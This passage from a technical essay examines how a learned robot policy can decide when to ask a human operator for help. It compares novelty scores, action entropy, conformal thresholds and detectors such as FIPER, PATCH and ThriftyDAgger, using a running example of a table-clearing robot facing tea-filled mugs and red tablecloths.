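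Neither subtraction transfers easily to a help trigger. Learning progress is known only after the robot has acted, seen the result and updated its model, which is too late to ask for help with that action. The critic can give an estimate in advance, but for a scene unlike any it has trained on, that estimate is a guess. Both methods also filter out only the novelty a model can't learn, so they would still count a red tablecloth, which is learnable but irrelevant to the task.

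### Features that ignore what the agent cannot affect

Another filter changes the features instead of the score. An inverse-dynamics model learns to predict which action the agent took between two successive observations. Its features must keep the information that reveals the action but can drop everything else. Static on a television doesn't depend on what the agent does, so it doesn't help predict the action and the features can leave it out.

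*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) studies a novelty bonus of this kind, E3B. For the current observation $o_t$, it is

$$b_t=\phi(o_t)^\top C_{t-1}^{-1}\phi(o_t),\qquad C_t=\sum_{i\le t}\phi(o_i)\phi(o_i)^\top+\lambda I,$$

where the sum runs over the current episode. Apart from its scaling, this is the posterior variance that random priors reproduce in the linear case, computed on inverse-dynamics features. In navigation tasks on a grid, the bonus comes close to a count of how often the agent has stood in each position. The features have then kept little except the agent's location.

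Ignoring what the agent can't control suits an explorer but not the table-clearing robot, which should stop when a child's hand appears over the rack even though it can't control the hand. The encoder may also fail to register tea in a mug. A network needs the position of the gripper and perhaps of the mug to infer how the arm moved between two pictures, but information about the mug's contents doesn't help. Inverse-dynamics training on demonstrations with empty mugs therefore does no more than the original training to make the encoder register tea.

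The filter can also let noise through if the agent causes it. In the MountainCar experiment, the features in the third row came from an inverse-dynamics model, and coverage fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. A burst of random numbers shows that the agent has used the extra control, so the features have to register the burst. Ideally they would record only that noise had appeared, but nothing forces the network to discard the details. A similar problem arises when a robot switches on a blender or turns its camera towards a window with moving leaves.

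### Disagreement about values and actions

A designer can also leave the input unchanged and measure uncertainty about the consequences for the task. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues for this with a linear bandit, where a vector $x$ describes each action and the action's average reward is $x^\top\theta$ for an unknown $\theta$. The paper fits a Gaussian density to past actions and computes a bonus that is high where the density is low. It plots this bonus next to the posterior uncertainty about the reward. The two don't correlate, and a density-based bonus can lead to arbitrarily poor decisions.

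The reward of an untried action can be less uncertain than that of a familiar one. Suppose an agent has tried the actions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ a hundred times each, with noise variance 1 and prior variance 1 for each entry of $\theta$. The posterior variance of the reward is $1/101\approx 0.0099$ for either action. The agent has never tried $(0.5,0.5)$, so a bonus based on simple counts would be as high as possible for that action. But the posterior variance of its reward is $0.5/101\approx 0.005$, half that of the familiar actions, because the data from both actions together determine its reward. Similarly, a robot that has cleared tables with red cloths and tables with glass mugs may know what to do with a glass mug on a red cloth, even though the combination is new.

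This filter identifies new combinations of familiar parts, but not whether a novelty is irrelevant to the task. If the demonstrations never varied the tablecloth or the contents of the mug, a linear model is equally uncertain about changes to either, whatever the rewards were. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the priors make its agent seek novelty even if the agent has never observed a reward. This helps an agent explore, but in a help trigger the same mechanism raises alarms over scenes where nothing is at stake.

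#### The value of asking

Disagreement about how good an action is need not affect the choice of action. If $q_k(x,a)$ is member $k$'s estimate of the value of action $a$ in scene $x$, the relevant quantity is

$$G(x)=\frac1K\sum_k\max_a q_k(x,a)\;-\;\max_a\frac1K\sum_k q_k(x,a).$$

The first term is the average value the robot would obtain if it learned, before acting, which member was correct. The second is the value of acting now on the members' average prediction. The difference is the value of an infallible helper, which decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information.

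The table gives two members' invented estimates for tipping a mug into the rack and for keeping it level.

| Scene | Member 1: tip / level | Member 2: tip / level | Variance of the value of tipping | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red tablecloth | 12 / 7 | 6 / 1 | 18 | 0 |
| Mug of tea | 9 / 7 | 3 / 7 | 18 | 1 |

The variance is the same in both scenes. In the red tablecloth scene, the members disagree about how well the job will go, but both prefer to tip the mug, so a helper would add nothing. In the tea scene, they prefer different actions.

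$G$ is useful only if the members disagree because of novelty that matters to the task. If the encoder discards information about the tea, every member ranks tipping the mug first and $G$ is zero. $G$ also depends on the form of the prior. If each action has its own random prior, the priors can reverse the order of two actions in any unfamiliar scene, including one with a red tablecloth. If each member instead has a single prior that depends only on the scene, it adds the same amount to every action and so can't change their order. This prevents the prior from causing false alarms, but also from making the members choose different actions in response to the tea.

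A robot trained by imitation usually proposes movements without estimating their value. Disagreement between proposed movements is a rough substitute for disagreement between value estimates, because two ensemble members may propose grips on a mug that are a few centimetres apart and would both succeed.

### Detectors that watch task performance

A task-driven detector measures task performance rather than the appearance of the scene. Farid, Veer and Majumdar developed the idea for robots in *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021). They train a policy together with a mathematical bound on how poorly it should perform on average in environments like those it was trained in. If its performance in new environments violates the bound, that is statistical evidence that they come from a different distribution and that the difference matters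 to the task.

Suppose such a bound shows that the table-clearing robot fails on at most 10% of familiar tables, and the robot then fails on four of five tables in a new restaurant. If the restaurant were like the training environments, the probability of four or more failures would be at most 0.0005. If the new restaurant merely has red tablecloths and the robot succeeds every time, the detector raises no alarm. The detector doesn't need features, pixel distances or a decision about which changes are relevant.

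The method can show that a robot doesn't belong in a restaurant only after the robot has failed there. One failure on one table is weak evidence, because it has a probability of up to 10% even in a familiar environment, but by then the robot may already have spilled tea on a customer.

An agent in NovelGym follows a plan and starts learning something new only when an action fails. When Goel and colleagues fenced off the trees it needed, its success rate dropped at first by about 40 percentage points, while agents that relied on learning alone failed completely until they had retrained. When they added a chest containing all the necessary materials, no planned action failed, so the agent never reacted to the chest, even though it would have saved work. This kind of trigger filters out harmless novelty well in a simulation, where a failed attempt wastes only a few steps.

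In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), Farid and other colleagues later trained a network on past successes and failures to predict failure from the robot's observations, with guaranteed bounds on missed failures and false alarms. Such a predictor could be used to stop the arm before it tips the mug. However, the guarantees cover environments from the same source as the training environments, and a predictor trained on empty mugs has no examples of failures involving tea.

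### Is feature collapse a useful invariance?

All this gives some support to the argument that feature collapse can be useful. An encoder that gives a table the same features whatever the colour of its cloth already ignores nuisance novelty of this kind. It has learned in training that colour doesn't affect the movement, and forcing it to preserve colour only brings the false alarms back. The CartPole agent did well without the correct pushing force, and a robot that stopped for every change in lighting would be useless.

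Prijatelj and colleagues describe the choice of features as a trade-off. General features contain more information about the input, so irrelevant changes in them can set off a novelty detector. Features closer to the task lose much of this irrelevant information, but the known classes determine what counts as irrelevant, so these features may also lose information that a later task needs.

Kinetics, the video collection they used, contains a clear example. Its first version had 400 activities, including "brushing hair". A later version relabeled some of those videos "combing hair" to separate combs from brushes. The original labels did not require an encoder to preserve that difference, and ignoring it was a useful invariance until the labels changed.

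They also tested what happens as a task grows by freezing encoders trained on the first version and adding new activities in ten stages, up to a total of 718. Performance declined over the stages even when the classifier on top of the encoder received correct labels for all the new training videos. They conclude that the frozen features don't generalise to the new activities. Part of the decline may simply be because choosing among 718 activities is harder than choosing among 400. Retraining the encoder at each stage would have separated these explanations.

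The defence of collapse therefore assumes that whatever was irrelevant in training stays irrelevant. Training data can't establish this. As in the earlier example with two coordinates, if every mug in the demonstrations is empty, a rule that ignores tea fits them as well as a rule that responds to it, however many demonstrations there are.

For the tablecloth, the data are more informative. If the demonstrations included cloths of many colours and the movement never depended on colour, that is real evidence that colour is irrelevant. This inference still assumes that the rule connecting scenes with movements stays the same. If the restaurant starts to put red cloths on tables that nobody should clear, colour will determine whether a table should be cleared. Boult and colleagues similarly warn about deciding in advance what matters to a task, because a new situation can affect the task in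 unpredictable ways.

### Information that can establish relevance

Since the original demonstrations can't show which novelty matters to the task, the designer has to bring in other information. New task labels are the most direct kind. Demonstrations with full mugs and red cloths show that a full mug changes the right movement and a red cloth doesn't. Training the encoder on them too favors features that keep the first difference and drop the second.

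The new demonstrations have to vary one thing at a time. Suppose full mugs appear only on red cloths and empty mugs only on white ones. Let one coordinate record the tea and the other the cloth, and take ten demonstrations at $(1,1)$ and ten at $(0,0)$, with noise variance 0.1 and prior variance 1 as before. The linear formula gives a variance of 0.50 for the weight on tea, half its prior value, because the robot can't tell whether the tea or the cloth requires a level movement. Ten more demonstrations at $(1,1)$ leave the variance at 0.50.

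The designer can resolve this quickly with an intervention. Putting a full mug on a white cloth adds a single demonstration at $(1,0)$, which reduces the variance for tea to 0.083 and the variance for the cloth from 0.50 to 0.092. No number of ordinary evenings in the restaurant would achieve this. The paired photographs used to test the encoder can also help here, if a demonstrator shows the right movement for each picture.

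The designer can only intervene on factors they think of, but the operator's answers while the robot is running can reveal others. Each time the robot stops, the operator can record whether the scene needed a different movement. The test procedure of Prijatelj and colleagues has a similar step, in which the software ranks new videos by priority for labeling and receives labels for none, half or all of them. A robot could use the operator's answers to train a second score that predicts from a scene's novelty whether the operator will change the movement.

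An answer such as "The red cloth is fine" could mean that the robot should ignore this cloth, all tablecloths or all colours. If the robot ignored all colours, it would also miss the brown of the tea. The operator should therefore mark the region of the picture that the answer concerns. The operator also gives answers only for scenes that stopped the robot. If the encoder has merged full mugs with empty ones, the robot never asks about them, so its record of answers won't reveal the mistake. The operator has to review a random sample of the scenes in which the robot acted alone to find such cases.

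## Setting the threshold for asking a human and judging the result

Even with a score that ranks the tea above the tablecloth, a designer has to choose the value at which the robot stops. Römer and colleagues built FIPER, a nearly complete help trigger that turns camera images and planned movements into an alarm. They compared its alarms with the outcomes of recorded runs, but did not have a human take over when an alarm went off.

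### From two scores to one alarm

At each decision, the robot's policy plans a short sequence of movements. FIPER then works in four steps:

1. *Novelty.* Compute the RND error $s_O$ on the policy's features, where the predictor can learn from few runs.
2. *Action entropy.* Sample between 30 and 256 plans from the policy, depending on the task, and sort the planned positions of the robot's hand into the cells of a grid. If a share $p_c$ of the plans falls into cell $c$, the entropy is $-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$. Compute this for each time step of the plan and add up the results to get $s_A$.
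3. *Window.* Add up each score over the last $w$ decisions, so that $\eta_O(t)=\sum_{k=0}^{w-1}s_O(t-k)$, and likewise for $\eta_A$.
4. *Alarm.* Raise an alarm if $\eta_O(t)>\gamma_O$ and $\eta_A(t)>\gamma_A$.

Entropy works well when the demonstrations show several good ways to do a task. If 16 of 32 plans reach for a mug's handle and 16 for its rim, the entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the two grips are. If all 32 plans end in different cells, the entropy is 5 bits. The variance might well be larger in the first case, even though the policy has only learned two good grips.

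The window keeps a single odd frame from stopping the robot. With a window of one decision, the detectors flagged most successful runs. Adding up scores from the start of the run made alarms late, because that method detected failed runs mainly by their greater length. Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that gave the best results on the test runs, so their figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The windows they chose for FIPER, 25 and 50 decisions, are longer than any chair-pushing run, so on that task the sum covered the whole run.

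The preference for features is supported by an experiment as well as an argument. An appendix reports that RND did significantly worse on raw images than on features, but it gives no numbers, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from a small number of successful runs, without any examples of failure. In its simplest form:

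1. Collect $M$ successful runs in familiar conditions.
2. For each run, keep only the highest value that the windowed score reached.
3. Sort these $M$ values and set the threshold to the $k$-th smallest, where $k=\lceil(M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$.

A new successful run from the same source then triggers an alarm with probability at most $\delta$, because its highest score is equally likely to take any rank among the $M+1$ runs. With 50 runs and $\delta=0.1$, the threshold is the 46th smallest value, and the new run exceeds it only if its highest score is among the top five of 51, which has a probability of 9.8%. Requiring a second score to be high as well can only remove alarms, so the bound also holds for FIPER's combined rule.

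Small calibration sets limit the choice of $\delta$. With ten runs, the threshold would have to be the 11th smallest of ten calibration values when $\delta$ is below $1/11$, so no finite threshold has the guarantee. Römer and colleagues used ten runs for each real-robot task and averaged their results over ten settings of $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.10, of which only 0.10 is large enough. At the other nine settings, an ordinary quantile of the calibration values is still finite but doesn't guarantee the bound.

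The proof also requires separate runs for training the RND predictor and for calibrating the threshold, but the experiments used the same runs for both. A predictor usually makes smaller errors on its own training runs than on new ones, so reusing the runs tends to set the threshold too low.

They tried two other kinds of threshold. A conformal band follows the average score over the course of a run and adds a margin, and it keeps the guarantee on false alarms for the whole run. A simpler time-varying threshold sets the limit at each time step from the scores at that step alone, and it loses that guarantee because every step can raise a false alarm. If each of 20 steps independently had a 5% chance of exceeding its limit, 64% of successful runs would trigger at least one alarm. Neighbouring scores rise and fall together, so the real figure would be lower.

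Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only false alarms on familiar, successful runs. Runs in a restaurant with red tablecloths don't count as familiar, so the robot may stop at every table there without violating the bound. The guarantee also doesn't limit missed failures, since a trigger that never asks for help satisfies it for every $\delta$.

### What requiring both scores achieves

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped block) and two tasks with real robots (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). To provoke failures, they changed the sizes of objects, the target positions, or the starting position of the rope or chair. They calibrated on the same successful runs they had used to train the RND predictor, 50 or 10 per task, and tested on 300 to 800 runs per simulated task and 20 per real one.

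Averaged over the tasks, balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone) was 0.67 for RND alone, 0.74 for action entropy alone and 0.78 for the two together. The choice of rule and threshold made a large difference:

| Alarm if | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Time of correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Conformal band | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
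| Both scores are high | Conformal constant | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Both scores are high | Time-varying | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Either score is high | Conformal band | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Either score is high | Conformal constant | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Either score is high | Time-varying | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The last column gives the average time as a share of the longest permitted run. With either conformal threshold, the combined rule raised false alarms on 13% to 16% of successful runs, above the targets of 1% to 10%. Römer and colleagues attribute the excess to the altered scenes, which the guarantee doesn't cover, and suspect that reusing training runs and the small calibration sets contributed.

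A rule that asks a human only when both scores are high misses any failure in which one score stays low. Both scores depend only on the features, so both stay low for an exactly collapsed input, and the "either" rule misses it too.

The rules give different results when the collapse is only partial. A half-full mug may shift the features too little to push the RND error above its threshold, but enough to reach a boundary between two learned movements and scatter the plans. The entropy is then high, but the "both" rule raises no alarm. It also raises none if a wine glass has clearly new features and the policy confidently grips it like a mug. In that case the encoder has preserved the difference, but the layers that choose the movement do not respond to it.

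Confident mistakes like this are common enough to need their own monitor. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) separates erratic behaviour, which shows in inconsistent plans, from failure to make progress with the task. Agia uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, to detect the second problem. Such a model might detect that the robot is about to tip a full mug, but only if the model identifies the tea and responds in time.

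### Base rates and the cost of a request

Between a third and two thirds of the test runs in each task failed. A robot in regular service should fail much less often, so a larger share of its alarms would be false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs would fail without help. With the time-varying thresholds and the "both" rule, the robot would raise about 46 useful alarms and 333 false ones, so only 12% of its requests for help would be useful. If half of the runs would fail, 72% would be useful. With 50 failures, the stricter conformal band would give 36 useful alarms and 152 false ones, or 19% useful.

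These numbers hold only if the measured rates apply to the restaurant. Three quarters of the test runs with blocks to sort or stack had altered scenes, and so did all the runs on real robots. A restaurant with mostly ordinary tables would probably have fewer false alarms.

The right threshold depends on what a request and a missed failure cost. Let $p(u)$ be the share of runs with score $u$ that would fail, $c$ the cost of a request, $L$ the loss from a failure and $r$ the probability that the helper prevents it. Acting alone has an expected cost of $p(u)L$, and asking costs $c+p(u)(1-r)L$. The robot should therefore ask when

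$$p(u)>\frac{c}{rL}.$$

If $p(u)$ rises with the score, the threshold $\tau$ is the score at which the two sides are equal. Suppose a request takes one minute of an operator's time, a spill takes 40 minutes to put right, and the operator prevents 80% of spills. The robot should then ask whenever the risk exceeds $1/(0.8\times40)$, or about 3.1%. That is below the average risk of 5%, so the robot should ask about some runs that are safer than average.

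The same calculation shows which of the tested rules has the lowest combined burden of requests and failures. The table assumes 50 failures in 1,000 runs and a helper who always succeeds, and it expresses the harm of one failure as an equivalent number of requests.

| Rule | Useful alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Cheapest of the four if a failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 50 | Up to about 5 requests |
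| Both high, conformal band | 36 | 152 | 14 | About 5 to 20 requests |
| Both high, time-varying | 46 | 333 | 4 | About 20 to 130 requests |
| Either high, time-varying | 50 | 903 | 0 | More than about 130 requests |

The "either" rule in the last row is hardly better than asking before every run. A designer might still prefer it if a spill could scald a customer. Römer and colleagues similarly suggest early, frequent alarms for surgical assistance. They suggest fewer alarms for a warehouse, where misplacing an object is rarely dangerous and a person has to check every false alarm.

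Alarms must also come in time. On average, the conformal band's correct alarms came almost halfway through the longest permitted run, while the time-varying threshold's came 30% of the way through. Some of the band's 36 "useful" alarms might therefore reach an operator after the tea has already spilled.

To use the cost rule, a designer has to estimate $p(u)$ from both successful and failed runs. If about 3% of the runs near the threshold fail, it takes more than 300 such runs, on average, to see ten failures. The runs should also cover the kinds of scene the robot will meet. If scenes with the red tablecloth get high scores but carry little risk of failure, $p(u)$ may fall as $u$ rises, and then no single threshold follows the cost rule.

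### False alarms on harmless novelty

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH*, measured the false alarms that a conformal guarantee does not cover. They collected 400 short recordings of two robot arms folding towels and placing cups in a rack, divided equally among four conditions: undisturbed work, clutter away from the robot's path, a hand or towel that briefly entered the work area, and an obstacle that stayed in the robot's path. Only the lasting obstacle should trigger an alarm.

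| Situation | Alarms from a monitor modelled on FIPER | Alarms from PATCH |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed work | 3% | 5% |
| Irrelevant clutter | 26% | 4% |
| Brief obstruction | 39% | 7% |
| Lasting obstruction | 86% | 97% |

The FIPER-style monitor raised a false alarm in one of every 33 undisturbed runs, but in a quarter of cases with harmless clutter. A designer who checked only undisturbed runs would have expected the lower rate.

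PATCH projects the planned path of the robot's hand into the camera image and widens it into a corridor, which marks the part of the image that matters. A second network predicts how the features of each image patch should look during normal work. PATCH ignores differences that the robot's own motion explains, and raises an alarm only if the remaining ones persist inside the corridor. When alarms were based on changes in image patches alone, 97% of the brief obstructions triggered one. Adding the corridor lowered this to 91%, predicting normal motion lowered it to 31%, and filtering out the robot's own motion and requiring the change to persist lowered it to 7%.

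A help trigger must also detect when the robot can resume. In 20 trials on the real robots, the FIPER-style monitor correctly signalled 16 of the disturbances but detected that the obstacle had gone only seven times. The robots completed six of the 20 tasks with this monitor and 17 with PATCH.

The corridor would exclude most of the red tablecloth and include the mug. But PATCH learned to detect obstructions, and its prediction relies partly on earlier frames of the same run. Tea that was in the mug from the start might therefore look normal. The method also needs a fixed, calibrated camera.

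### Failure detectors from 2026

Seligmann and colleagues made the opposite choice to FIPER. Their detector, VLA-FAIL, raises an alarm if *either* the last-layer features are far from the training data or successive plans disagree. Consecutive plans overlap because each covers more steps than the robot carries out before it plans again. The detector measures how much the plans differ where they overlap, divides this by the speed of the movement and averages the result over time. A gap of one centimetre therefore counts for more when the robot is slowly inserting a mug into a rack than when its arm swings freely.

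This comparison uses plans the robot has already made, so it takes much less computation than sampling dozens of new ones. VLA-FAIL added about 1% to 2% to the time per decision. FIPER's entropy score, which needed 32 samples per decision, was too slow to run live on the same two policies.

Neither approach was better in every case. With the larger policy, π0.5, the area under the precision-recall curve on the drawer task was 0.68 for VLA-FAIL and 0.31 for FIPER's entropy score. On the mixer task, it was 0.79 for VLA-FAIL and 0.93 for the entropy score. These comparisons did not include FIPER's full rule.

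VLA-FAIL sets constant thresholds by conformal calibration because some tasks vary too much in length for a time-varying threshold. Seligmann and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for the detector. An "either" rule, which raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold, still has a weaker bound if both calibrations meet the conditions of the proof. If each score causes false alarms on at most a share $\delta$ of familiar successes, the two together cause them on at most $2\delta$. A designer who wants a false-alarm rate of at most 10% overall therefore has to calibrate each score at 5%, which requires at least 19 successful runs.

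*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) feeds a small recurrent network only two numbers, the disagreement between overlapping plans and the size of the planned movement, and ignores the camera images and the policy's features. Unlike FIPER, it trains on runs labelled as successes or failures, 50 per task in the main comparison. It then sets a conformal threshold from successful runs, targeting a false-alarm rate of 15%.

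Using only the first quarter of each run, ActProbe separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.758. In a smaller comparison, ActProbe scored 0.697 and a reproduction of FIPER scored 0.670 on tasks from the training set, while on new tasks they scored 0.721 and 0.710. Performance was much weaker on a real robot. Huang and colleagues took a detector trained in simulation with a different robot body and tested it on 12 attempts to pick up a pear and 12 to pick up a milk carton. It was right on six of the pear attempts and five of the milk carton attempts, which is about chance level. Two competing detectors did worse. One was right on two pear attempts and three milk carton attempts, and the other on none and one. A threshold calibrated in simulation should therefore be recalibrated on the real robot before use.

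A detector that uses only movements also can't detect the tea until the movement changes. If the policy tips full and empty mugs with equal confidence, both of ActProbe's inputs look normal until the tea spills.

### Asking about novelty and risk within a budget

A robot can also set its threshold by the amount of help available. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the supervisor specify the share of time steps in which the robot may ask for help. The robot asks if its situation is novel *or* risky:

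- *Novelty* is the variance of the actions proposed by an ensemble of policies, each trained on a resampled copy of the demonstrations.
- *Risk* is one minus the estimated probability that the current policy will reach the goal, with later success counting for less.

For a target rate of 1%, each threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores in situations the robot has already visited. In a simulated task where the robot had to pick up a ring and put it over a peg, novelty triggered a request to the human 1.15% of the time and risk did so 0.79% of the time.

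Hoque and colleagues use "or" because they trust the risk estimate only near the situations it has trained on, so a low estimated risk shouldn't cancel a novelty alarm. The same reasoning counts against FIPER's rule, which requires both high novelty and high action entropy. Low entropy can therefore cancel a novelty alarm, even though the entropy comes from a policy that may be equally unreliable in a new scene. FIPER's good results with this rule suggest that low entropy is often informative anyway.

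After training with both signals, novelty and risk, the robot put the ring over the peg without help in 73 of 100 attempts. After training with either signal alone, it succeeded in 49. With help available, it succeeded in all 20 attempts using both signals, in 18 using novelty alone and in 12 using risk alone. The ensemble had no random priors, so its members could agree in a new situation for the reasons given at the start.

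A later method, Diff-DAgger, triggers a request for help when the policy's training loss on a proposed plan is high. When Seligmann and colleagues tested this score with π0.5 on six real-robot tasks, the area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.51 for a task with cups to 0.92 for stacking.

A budget keeps the workload predictable, but it also implicitly sets how many requests it is worth making to avoid one failure. If the restaurant allows 188 requests per 1,000 runs, it has in effect chosen the conformal band in the earlier table, which treats one failure as being as bad as 5 to 20 requests. The percentile also comes from past situations, so the robot may use up its budget within an hour on the first evening with red tablecloths.

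#### Effects on the people who answer

Hoque and colleagues define the burden on a supervisor as

$$B=C\,(\ell+I),$$

where $C$ is the number of requests, $I$ the average number of actions per request and $\ell$ the time lost in switching to the robot and back. They then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. SafeDAgger, one of the older triggers in the comparison, asks when it predicts that the robot's action would differ from the human's. LazyDAgger adds a stricter condition for returning control, which makes interventions longer and less frequent.

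| Trigger | Requests | Human actions | Card pairs found | Robot tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 9.2 |

If each switch takes as much time as ten actions, the burden is 455 steps for SafeDAgger, 320 for LazyDAgger and 258 for ThriftyDAgger. Participants also reported less frustration and mental effort with LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger than with SafeDAgger. The effect of interruptions on the card game is less clear. LazyDAgger made less than half as many requests as SafeDAgger, but participants found only about three more pairs, and results varied between people by about eight pairs. ThriftyDAgger made only two fewer requests than LazyDAgger, yet participants found 12 more pairs. Better robot policies and fewer human actions probably account for much of that difference.

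The study counted requests without recording which were false alarms, so it doesn't show whether people start to ignore a robot that usually asks for help unnecessarily. In the base-rate example, the time-varying threshold produces 46 useful alarms to the conformal band's 36, but it also produces 333 false ones. If those false alarms lead operators to approve more than about a fifth of the useful requests without making a correction, the time-varying threshold prevents fewer failures than the conformal band. A designer can measure how often this happens by mixing in a few staged requests that clearly need a correction and counting how many the operators approve without one.

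### What an answer should change

When an operator takes over, they demonstrate the right movement to the robot in a scene that was difficult for it. In ThriftyDAgger, the policy trains on the human's actions after each run, and the risk estimate trains on both the human's and the robot's actions. A system based on RND should also train its predictor on the scene, as Biré and colleagues' system does.

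The predictor should train on images of a scene only if the policy has learned from that scene too. Suppose the operator removes the mug of tea by hand and presses "continue". If the predictor trains on the images anyway, the next mug of tea will register as familiar, even though the policy still hasn't learned how to handle it.

When the operator takes over and keeps the mug level, we also can't tell from the record whether the robot would have spilled the tea. The system should therefore store the movement the robot had planned and compare it with the operator's. ThriftyDAgger already computes the squared difference between the two, and returns control to the robot only when both this difference and the estimated risk are low. A small difference is good evidence that the request was unnecessary, but a large one doesn't prove that the robot would have failed, since two different grips can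 both work. Over time, these records give an estimate of $p(u)$.

After the policy or the predictor changes, the designer has to calibrate the threshold again with new runs, which must include those with false alarms. Runs without an alarm need no checking, but using only those lowers the threshold with each recalibration. With $\delta=0.1$, the first threshold lies at the 90th percentile of successful runs. If the designer discards the runs above it and calibrates again, the next threshold lies at the 90th percentile of the remainder, which is the 81st percentile of all successful runs. The false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 19%, and then to 27% after another round.

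### Guarantees for learning when to ask

Conformal calibration limits false alarms, and a different theory limits the harm a robot causes while it learns when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that receives inputs one at a time and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the right action. The payoff $\mu_t(x,a)$, which the agent never observes, is the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe for input $x$ at time $t$. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of all its payoffs, and its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

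They prove that, in general, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid every one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes, they give an algorithm whose regret and share of steps with a question both approach zero over time.

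This guarantee is stronger than most in learning theory. Standard results only require the average regret per step to approach zero, which an agent could satisfy with 100 extra spills in 10,000 runs and 1,000 in a million. Here, the *total* extra probability of catastrophe approaches zero. However, the guarantee is relative to the mentor, so a careless operator can still lead to spills. It also describes a limit as time goes to infinity, so a restaurant can't use it to predict how many questions to expect in the first month.

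The result depends on an assumption called local generalisation. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, there must be a constant $L$ such that for all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

An action the mentor chose for a similar input must be almost as safe as the one the mentor would choose now. The inputs can be any features of the situation. The algorithm doesn't need to know $L$ or have detailed access to the features, but suitable features must exist.

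Feature collapse violates this assumption. Let $x$ be the mug of tea and $x'$ an empty one, and suppose that holding the mug of tea level is always safe, while tipping it is safe with probability 0.2. The left-hand side is then 0.8. If the encoder maps both mugs to the same features, the distance between them is zero, so no value of $L$ satisfies the inequality.

With the earlier pixel distance of 28, raw pixels satisfy the inequality for this pair if $L$ is at least 0.029. But at the red tablecloth's distance of 490, even the smallest such $L$ makes the right-hand side about 14. Two probabilities never differ by more than 1, so the inequality no longer restricts anything, and a safe demonstration on a white cloth gives no assurance about a red one. An agent that relied on this distance would have good reason to ask about the tablecloth.

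*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions permanently change the situations they face later, such as a robot that breaks a cup. The agent's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than time. The agent still has to transfer knowledge between similar states, so the designer needs a distance measure that puts full mugs far from empty ones and red cloths close to white ones.
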